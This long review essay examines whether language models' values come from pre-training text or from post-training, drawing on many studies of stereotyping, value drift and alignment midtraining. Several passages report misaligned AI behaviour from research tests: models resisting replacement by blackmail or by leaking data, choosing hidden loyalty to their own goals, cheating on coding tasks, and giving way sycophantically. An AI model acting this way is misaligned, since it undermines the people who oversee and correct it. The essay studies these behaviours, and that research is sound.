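Sceptics object that a model told to answer as a Jordanian may produce a caricature that happens to match the national average. In experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, naming the country made a model's stories more similar to one another, and another model judged them more stereotypical. Adjusting the model's internal activity to favour the local culture made its answers local but kept them more varied, so the stereotypes seem to come partly from the prompt.

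*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models predicted the answers of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. Giving the models each person's age, education, occupation and similar details improved the predictions of five of them. But for 55% to 83% of people, those five models' predictions were closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about 50% of the time.

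Some of this pull towards the middle is good prediction. If a model knows only that someone is a 45-year-old graduate, the typical answer of such people is its safest guess, and even a perfect forecaster would stay close to the middle. But good prediction cannot explain all of it, because giving one model the details made its predictions less accurate while still moving them towards the middle for 69% of people. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the list of details with a conversation, the share of people GPT-5.1 drew towards the middle fell from 81% to 32%, with a modest loss of accuracy.

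Given this objection, a recovery under prompting is evidence only that the model has linked a country with certain answers, and so that its first answer did not come from a complete lack of knowledge. The model may still not accurately represent how people in that country disagree or what a particular user believes.

A model may also apply an outdated stereotype. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage and duty to parents, from users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), the advice scored higher than local survey answers by 0.76 on average and by 1.85 in Nigeria. In Japan, it scored 0.43 lower, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text.

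The Japanese result may have a simpler explanation. Of the ten countries, Japan had the most individualist survey score and Nigeria the least, so identical advice for everyone could look too individualist in Nigeria and too group-minded in Japan. The advice did change when users named their country, but perhaps not enough to match such large differences. Each gap is also measured by comparing AI judges' ratings of advice with answers to survey questions on related subjects, so its exact size means little.

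### One request, three causes

Suppose a woman in Malawi asks an assistant in English, "My mother can no longer live alone. What should I do?" Most families she knows would expect a relative to take the mother in. The assistant suggests assessing the mother's needs, comparing care homes and limiting how much the daughter does herself.

A model's tendency to favor the majority answer could produce this reply. Suppose 70% of the relevant English text recommends professional care and 30% assumes the mother will live with family. At a temperature of 1, three in ten users would get the family answer. At 0.5, fewer than one in six would, and at 0 none would, even though the model had learned both views.

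The mismatch could also come from a default the model uses when a question doesn't specify a country. The model may have learned that Malawian families usually care for parents at home, but the daughter's question doesn't mention Malawi. If she adds "I live in Malawi" and the advice changes to sharing the work among relatives, the model had learned the fact but didn't use it in its first answer.

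Suppose the new advice says that the eldest son should take the mother in, but her community expects a daughter to do so. The model may be filling a gap with a custom common in text about other places. If it gives suitable advice only after the daughter explains her community's custom, missing knowledge is the more likely cause. A web search might help if someone has described the custom online.

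The daughter may also disagree with the custom, or be unable to leave a job in another city. The assistant cannot infer either from her country's name, so it would have to ask her.

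## Whether post-training replaces what pre-training taught

An assistant's developers train it on example conversations after pre-training, and these may teach it to recommend care homes to the daughter in Malawi whatever its corpus contained. If post-training replaces the values a model learned from web text, the skew in that text matters little to users, and most of the mismatch comes from the developers' choice of examples. If those values persist, better examples will correct only part of the mismatch.

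### How quickly fine-tuning changes a model's stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each written answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

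The researchers compared two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and responses, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. The models soon took on the stance of whichever dataset they were trained on, though both were meant only to teach models to follow instructions. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability had almost peaked after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive one by 15. A Qwen model of similar size moved in the same directions.

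Preference optimisation usually changed the models' stances much less. The researchers tried three methods on two standard datasets, and most shifts on the topics they tabulated were at most 13 points, although one method raised support on climate change by 27. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets differed mainly in length, tone and style, so they provided little training signal for changing stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs with contrasting stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO, a related method, raised it by 15. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left support unchanged.

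Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change a model's stance within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. But neutrality is partly a style of answering, and a model that has learned to list both sides of a debate may still favor one side when a user asks for practical advice. The researchers also started from models that had already been pre-trained and left the influence of pre-training to later work.

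### What a second round of training can undo

Liu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of two groups' opinions exaggerates the majority's share, and they tested whether further training could reverse this. They measured a model's preference with an agreement score. If the groups are Democrats and Republicans, the score is the number of answers that match the Democrats' most common answer, divided by the number that match either party's. If 80 answers match the Democrats' and 20 match the Republicans', the score is 0.8. If 70% of the training examples were Democratic, the model has exaggerated the majority's share by 0.1.

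The study used three divisions of the American public (party, education and religion) and five training sequences, all starting with SFT. Even on questions that the training data did not cover, the models' preferences moved towards the larger group. Most of this shift came as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and larger majorities added little. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data. Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general tasks and when they started with models that had already received ordinary post-training, so it doesn't depend on training models only on opinion questions.

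To study reversal, researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different party preferences, with agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then retrained each copy on every mixture of examples from 0 to 100% Democratic. A second round of SFT made all eleven neutral when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models' preferences little, and the most partisan models became neutral only when a clear majority of the examples favored the other party. When the later training included GRPO, some models did not become neutral with any mixture.

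The preferences in this experiment came from earlier fine-tuning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a preference learned from the corpus. But web text would rarely produce a preference as extreme as 0.99, and a balanced round of SFT could probably correct many milder ones, at least on the questions it covered.

Models with similar final preferences could still differ in how easily those preferences changed. For models that favoured Democrats after three stages of training, the table shows how many Democratic answers became Republican after the models were prompted to switch, or after they were fine-tuned on Republican answers.

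| Preference after the first stage | Switched by the prompt (%) | Switched by fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11 | 28 |
| Neutral | 54 | 41 |
| Republican | 6 | 83 |

The models that had once favoured Republicans resisted the prompt, but fine-tuning moved them back towards favouring Republicans much more easily than it moved models that had favoured Democrats throughout. The difference was smaller after two stages of training instead of three (37% against 26%). Later training had changed these models' answers without removing every effect of the first stage.

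### Who chooses the examples

According to Chalkidis's survey of documentation published up to August 2025, developers acting for their companies generally decide what post-training should achieve. They rarely explained whether helpfulness or harmlessness should take priority when the two conflicted. They described how people compared responses but gave few details about how they selected and trained these raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected their ratings. Developers had also come to rely more on examples and ratings from other models.

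Examples written by a model can pass on its preferences unintentionally. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The data contained no opinion questions, yet the smaller models consistently leaned towards the preferences of the model whose answers they were trained on. A developer who picks a model to write arithmetic solutions may therefore also be influencing the values of the model trained on them.

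### Text about AI

The argument that what pre-training taught survives post-training rests on experiments that change the text a model learns from before post-training and keep post-training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training text. The AI systems in these texts behaved well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

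The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations for 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned option when a prompt described them as AI assistants.

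| Training text | Questions with matching documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option on 34% of the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training evidently does more than weaken what models learned in pre-training.

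Post-training had little chance to remove the difference, because its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training also included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The timing of the documents mattered little. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents were added throughout pre-training, and 15.2% when a tenth as many were added in a short extra stage at the end.

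### Post-training as the choice of a character

The two sides of this dispute may be describing parts of one process. Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a base model has many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example, on this view, is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Post-training would then largely determine a model's values, while pre-training would determine which characters are available and what other traits come with them.

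Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. Lu and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that a pattern of activity associated with the Assistant already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern that promotes misbehaviour in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. A model's behaviour can also resemble fiction. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

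However, the paperclip prompt was close to a request for a story, and a model could use the same internal patterns to represent characters with very different values. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns that survive from pre-training, which would make it look as if more had survived than actually did. The dispute is largely about how much fine-tuning it takes to move a model from one character to another, which the theory does not predict.

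### Why fine-tuned models might slip back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to their pre-training distribution, a property they call elasticity. They compare training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one, and a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

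Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔKLᵢ is the change in the divergence between the model and that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, a little further training on other data should worsen the model's fit to the post-training data 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pre-trained state. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Scores initially fell faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via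 Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single examples, proposing that the examples that differ most from an aligned model's predictions do the most to make it revert.

These experiments confirm that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, but they are less convincing about the cause. Unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whatever its pre-training was like, and a score can stop falling because it is already near its minimum. The theory also assumes that the model learns all its data together, but the order matters. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents changed base models most when they came late in training.

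### Teaching values before the examples

Fine-tuning examples are often consistent with more than one value, and earlier training text can determine which value a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a liking for things associated with America. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

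The method also worked in a more realistic test, in which a model managing a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents that explain how a model should think about being replaced, followed by fine-tuning on short conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on responses that included reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with up to 80,000 such responses, fine-tuning alone did about as well for Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought its rate close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed, at least on tests this easy.

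In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) taught models values from the first step of pre-training. They wrote a constitution for an assistant and had another model use its principles to write short first-person comments for about 10% of the pre-training documents. They put a special marker before each comment and later used the same marker to introduce the assistant's replies in conversation. The comments made up about 0.55% of the tokens. Some models with 3 billion parameters were trained on the comments throughout pre-training, some only near the end and others not at all.

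After identical fine-tuning, the models with comments throughout chose the risky option in unfamiliar dilemmas about AI 18 points less often than those without any, and 19 points less often than those with comments only near the end. The models with comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Varying the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0 to 60% hardly changed these results. The early comments were no better than late ones at preventing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

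In another test, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Models that had seen the comments throughout pre-training cited the missing article at 21% of the rate they did after full fine-tuning, while ordinary models never cited it. Post-training can therefore elicit something that appears only in the pre-training text.

The early comments improved results on the dilemmas much less when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original responses instead of responses in the same reflective style. The models were too small to give reliable free-form answers, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. Earlier in the project, models with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text showed an advantage of only 2 to 4 points on the dilemmas. The advantage may keep growing with scale, but two sizes are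 too few to establish a trend.

### Whether human text already supplies human norms

The added documents in these studies might be unnecessary if ordinary text already teaches a model how people ought to behave. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that it largely does. To predict what follows a promise, an accusation or an excuse, a model has to learn that people are expected to keep promises and answer accusations, and that someone who makes an excuse accepts that there was a standard to meet. Post-training then makes some of these learned responses more likely. The essay explains models' cheating and bluffing as behavior also learned from text, since people do both under pressure, and concludes that models pick up people's faults along with their norms.

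One objection is that a model can know norms without following them, just as an actor who can play both saints and villains need not be a saint. The Cosmos Institute replies that this knowledge makes post-training work. It suggests that the theory would fail if developers could align a system just as easily without any human-generated content, including human feedback. This would be hard to test on anything resembling a current assistant.

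Even if the argument is right, it mainly concerns norms that most societies share, such as keeping promises and not stealing. It gives no reason to expect balance where societies disagree. A model could learn from web text that children have duties to their parents and still learn one region's idea of what those duties are.

Models' tendency to give way when a user disagrees appears without any planted documents, and their training histories offer some evidence about it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured this tendency in 741 saved versions from 30 series of open models. Their test used 240 short moral accounts, including one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supplied the assistant's first verdict, had the user contradict it, and measured how much more often the model changed the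 verdict than after a neutral remark.

In most series, models already gave way under pressure before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the measure of giving way rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps after midtraining introduced instruction-like text. Post-training then raised the measure in some series and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 points across 29 series. But results from pre-training predicted little about which accounts the released model would give way on. For an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, after accounting for changes without pressure, the results after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%.

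The first of those figures is expected, because the version after preference optimisation had almost finished training. The comparison with the other assistant is more informative, because the two share all their pre-training. If values develop in the same way, a corpus could give a model a general leaning, while post-training determines which questions make it noticeable to users.

### When the effect disappears

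In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on as many about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

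On the original two-option questions, the three versions still scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The order did not hold on tests that resembled the documents less closely. In five of seven tests of chat behaviour, the two versions trained on documents about AI scored about the same. The version trained on documents about good behaviour did better on a blackmail test, and the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, in tests that included coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

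OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which would help it learn good behaviour later. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that inserting the documents earlier might have a longer-lasting effect, and that some models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a more direct way to make the effect disappear. They invented a dispatcher's job, in which a model chooses a ship and crew for a trading voyage. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In a later test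 where the motives led to different choices, the version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these figures to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the first model still explained and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who tested it only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

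The documents were also a poor substitute for examples. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, documents about the other two raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with them from 19% to 53%. A smaller model's compliance rose only from 26% to 37%. In a separate experiment with a Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when fine-tuning used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without reasoning. With reasoning, models sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

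### What could reconcile the results

The table compares what each study added with what its later training covered.

| Study | Tokens added | Later training on the tested behaviour | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion | Very little | Large on questions close to the documents |
| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion | Examples that agreed | Large on new dilemmas |
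| Li and colleagues | 41 million | Examples that agreed | Large in agent tests, but smaller with plentiful reasoning examples |
| OpenAI | 340 million | None | Small close to the documents, mostly absent elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | Examples that fitted both motives | Large |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million | 2% of examples conflicted | Much reduced |

The content of the later examples explains the pattern better than the amount of earlier text does, since 41 million tokens worked in one study and 340 million mostly failed in another. The earlier text influenced behaviour in new situations when the later examples agreed with it. When they did not address the behaviour, that influence lasted mainly on questions that resembled the earlier text, and a few conflicting examples were enough to overcome it.

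The last result is less surprising than the figure of 2% suggests, because the other 98% of the examples were consistent with both motives, so every example that distinguished between them pointed the same way. If training works like weighing evidence about a character, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the ambiguous examples should have no effect on the choice between motives. Suppose a model's earlier reading gives odds of 9 to 1 that the dispatcher follows the charter, and each conflicting example is only 1.05 times as likely to come from a profit-seeker as from a charter-follower. Then 164 conflicting examples multiply the odds for profit by 1.05¹⁶⁴, or about 3,000, which brings them to more than 300 to 1. The real models changed less than this, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows how a strong prior can persist through thousands of ambiguous examples and still be reversed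 by a much smaller number of conflicting ones.

The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. Tice and colleagues found late documents nearly as effective as early ones, while Minder and colleagues found that late comments had no effect on choices in dilemmas. The dilemmas were further from the training text than the test Tice and colleagues used, so early exposure may matter mainly for applying values to new situations. But neither study repeated its pre-training with different random seeds, so chance could account for some of the disagreement.

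The method of post-training probably matters too. The three studies that found the most lasting effects used SFT, in one case followed by DPO, and the two that tried reinforcement learning found weak or inconsistent effects. However, Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues in which some effects survived reinforcement learning. Because companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, results from SFT alone may overstate how much of pre-training remains in a deployed assistant.

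These findings suggest that the values a model expresses come mainly from post-training on some subjects and from pre-training on others. Developers have many examples of how to answer questions about immigration, so post-training probably sets the tone and stance of those answers. They are unlikely to have examples about which child should care for a parent in a particular part of Malawi, so the pre-training corpus may supply that answer. The division cannot be complete, because fine-tuning Liu and colleagues' models on some opinions also changed their answers to questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

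### An experiment with ordinary text

Most of these studies added synthetic documents about AI or an invented charter to the training data. Those documents repeat one message thousands of times, whereas ordinary text about family or religion is spread over millions of pages that disagree with one another. No study here varied the mix of views in ordinary text and then tracked the effect through post-training. Ceron and colleagues did examine ordinary text, and found a correlation between documents and models' stances on eight policy issues, but this correlation can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training.

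A direct test would start with 30 issues on which societies differ and find real web pages that take a position on each. Researchers would build three corpora by choosing among those pages. In each corpus, one position would have 30% of the relevant pages on ten issues, 50% on another ten and 70% on the rest. The issues would rotate so that each appeared once at every level across the three corpora. Matching the pages by subject, source and quality would keep other differences small. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, so pre-training three models at that scale would take about 60,000 hours.

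Each base model would then receive the same post-training, with balanced examples on half of the issues and none on the other half. The researchers would test each model before post-training and again after SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, using requests for written advice and survey questions in several wordings. They could measure persistence by how much the corpus still affected the answers. Suppose raising a position's share of pages from 30% to 70% raised its share of the base model's answers by 40 points, but the final model's by only 10. A quarter of the effect would then have survived.

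If much of the mismatch survived post-training even on the issues with balanced examples, developers would have to change the corpus or use much more post-training to remove it. If it survived only on the other issues, they would need to cover more issues in post-training. If almost none survived on either set of issues, the values of deployed models would depend mainly on the examples and rewards developers choose.

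## What the training text should match, and whether it can

Developers who change a corpus need to decide what it should match. Researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from a population's, but no measurement can show that the two should agree. Researchers have proposed different ideas of a better target, and these would require different corpora.

### A corpus in proportion to society

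Grieve and colleagues want a corpus to represent a society's varieties of language accurately, from novels by Scottish women to phone calls between Canadians. They argue that a society's values show in how its members use language, so a corpus that balanced these varieties would convey those values without anyone having to list them. They also expect such a corpus to reduce models' stereotyping of some groups, which they attribute partly to those groups having had little chance to portray themselves in the training text.

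The right proportions depend on whether people or countries should count equally. Indians would supply about 18% of a world corpus if every person had an equal share, but about 0.5% if every country did. The right mix of settings is also hard to choose, because people talk far more than they write. A corpus that matched actual language use would be mostly casual conversation, which would teach a model little chemistry. Even a corpus that balanced speakers perfectly might not balance their beliefs, because people leave so many of them unstated.

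A proportional corpus would reproduce a society's prejudices, so Grieve and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the language of disadvantaged groups or of groups whose worldview the society wants to encourage. Someone then has to decide which worldviews to encourage, and the corpus no longer simply matches society.

### A corpus better than society

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the corpus so that a model learns good values "from training token 1 onward". The text would recount the experiences of a single narrator, who might read *Moby Dick* or learn forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land. They expect that a model taught knowledge and values together would be harder to turn against those values. They report no experiment, but Minder and colleagues tested a similar idea with their first-person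 comments.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) applies a more limited version of this idea to harmful web pages. It used a language model to rewrite the pages to explain the risks, instead of deleting them, which produced more than 100 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on synthetic documents about the company's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a test with a fictional scenario, this training cut a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

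Few people would object to less blackmail, but people agree less about religion or family duty. Aydin and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to write down a code of values, because a model could absorb values from good text as children do from good company. Someone must still choose or write that text. Aydin and colleagues expect existing language models to do most of the rewriting and to pass on the values they acquired in post-training. The companies that trained those models would then largely determine what counts as better. Aydin and colleagues also accept that a model trained this way might adapt less easily to other purposes, though they doubt that an ordinary base model is neutral.

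### Models that serve several value systems

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should accommodate people with different values, and defines three ways for a model to do so. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these ways with the question of whether a country should drastically reduce immigration.

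An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. Asked whether to reduce immigration, it would give arguments for and against from several political and moral viewpoints. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to set these limits, and a window that is too wide creates false balance by treating a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Reporting how much support each answer has would help. An earlier system produced such responses by combining a main model with several models of particular communities, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small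 model to write them directly.

A steerably pluralistic model answers from a viewpoint the user chooses. It could oppose the reduction from a far-left perspective or support it from a far-right one. Developers have to decide which viewpoints to allow. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, as happened when researchers told models to answer as a typical person from a particular country.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for simulating a survey but strange for giving advice. If 80% of Malawians would take in an ageing mother, a model matched to them would advise one daughter in five, chosen by chance, against doing so. The model would also give a harmful opinion most of the time if most of the population held it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with harmful opinions and leave open which population a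 general assistant such as ChatGPT should represent.

Only the distributional kind needs text in the right proportions, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest pre-training on more text from the target population to achieve it. For the other two kinds, 2% of the relevant text could be enough to represent a view, provided the model learns the view well enough to explain it. Poor learning of rare material is therefore a bigger obstacle to them than an unequal balance of views.

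Pluralism offers less help when an assistant has to act. Suppose an assistant moderates a forum and someone posts a cartoon that mocks a religion. The assistant must either leave the cartoon up or take it down, and listing the arguments does not decide which. Shetty and colleagues note that Overton pluralism does not suit one-word answers either. The assistant could follow the forum owner's rules or the views of most members, but then it would be applying only one value system.

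### A broad corpus, corrected afterwards

Developers could also keep unwanted text in the corpus and rely on later training to suppress its effects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo models of 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same amount of text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from a test that includes hostile statements about minorities.

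| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. Li and colleagues found that models trained partly on 4chan posts represented toxicity more distinctly, which they think lets steering suppress it with less damage to other abilities. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training text, steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered model trained only on C4.

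This is good evidence that removing bad text can make a small model harder to correct. It is less informative about large models, since the models tested were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Toxicity is also an easy case, because most people want less of it and software can score it. Where societies disagree, someone still has to decide which way to correct the model, and keeping the corpus broad only postpones that decision to post-training. Anyone who uses the base model without correction also gets more toxic text.

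### Reweighting the text that exists

The cheapest way to change a corpus's balance is to train on scarce text several times. If a source makes up a fraction s of the corpus, and the model trains on it k times but on everything else once, the source's new share is

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

In the earlier example of two equal populations, the poorer one supplied about 5% of the text. It would take about 18 passes through the poorer population's text to give the two equal shares.

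Each extra pass teaches the model less. The scaling law in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) treats k passes through a text as worth

1 + r(1 − e^(−(k − 1)/r))

times as much as one pass, where r is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If r is 15, 4 passes are worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and 100 passes are worth 16 times as much. The value can never exceed 1 + r, so as *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, even unlimited computing power cannot extract more. That study also found that diffusion models get more out of repeated text than models that predict the next token.

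A Romanian project shows how little reweighting can achieve when one kind of text dominates. In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) assembled 92.4 billion words of Romanian from nine sources. To give models more well-edited and official text, Rotaru included Wikipedia ten times and court and parliamentary records three times. Wikipedia's share rose from 0.031% to 0.302%, but the web's share fell only from 88.89% to 87.92%. Raising Wikipedia's share to 3% would have meant including it about 100 times. Rotaru cites evidence that repetition does little harm up to about four passes but clear harm beyond sixteen.

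Developers can also discard some of the plentiful text. With Wikipedia limited to four passes, Rotaru would have to discard about 96% of everything else to bring Wikipedia up to 3%. Fewer than 4 billion words would remain, and the model would not learn most of the facts in the discarded pages.

Rotaru concludes that improving the web text would do more. About a fifth of the corpus had almost no diacritics, the marks that distinguish *fată* (a girl) from *fata* (the girl). One strictly filtered collection had none of this damaged text, but it made up only 8.2% of the corpus. Rotaru wanted better Romanian rather than different values, but the same arithmetic applies to any scarce text. Even if a model trained on them sixteen times, a community's few hundred pages would still be a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of words.

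### Collecting more text

Developers need new text when they cannot safely repeat text they have already used. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of web text grows roughly linearly while computing power for training grows exponentially, and text in languages other than English is especially scarce.

Common Crawl relies on speakers of these languages to suggest sites because its small team speaks only a handful of languages, and because it believes languages belong to their communities. In the first year of this Web Languages project, 67 people made 266 contributions and added more than 4,700 addresses (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*). Speakers had not yet checked the files for 42 languages. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, so the effect may be larger than these numbers suggest.

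Such lists take a lot of work. In 2026, researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a larger list of 30,000 Arabic domains, which ten native speakers had judged for quality over about four months. Common Crawl kept 18,200 of them after removing poor, unreachable and non-Arabic sites. It could infer a country for only about a quarter of the domains, which makes it hard to balance countries such as Egypt and Sudan. The researchers had found the domains in earlier Common Crawl archives, so the donation will add pages from known sites but won't reach people who had never published.

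Software also has to recognise a language before anyone can collect text in it. For *CommonLID*, Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had people label web text in 109 languages. They found that existing tests overestimate how accurately software identifies many of these languages.

Even a perfect sample of the open web, which Skrenta says is Common Crawl's aim, would leave out people who publish nothing. To include them, researchers would have to interview or record them with their consent, and probably pay them.

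### Translation and synthetic text

Translation adds text in languages that have little of it, but keeps the original writer's assumptions. An American advice column translated into Chichewa, a language of Malawi, would still tell the daughter to compare care homes. Developers of earlier Romanian models relied heavily on translated instructions. For Rotaru, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B instead wrote 178,502 training entries directly in Romanian, on topics drawn from Romanian web addresses. This avoids awkward translations, but the answers still depend on what an American company's model had learned about Romania. Models can pass on political preferences even through solutions to arithmetic problems, so synthetic text in any language may carry the values of the model that wrote it.

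Synthetic text is at least plentiful. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents about AI, totaling about 11 billion tokens. Adding such documents to a model's training text lowered its average score on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

### What filtering costs

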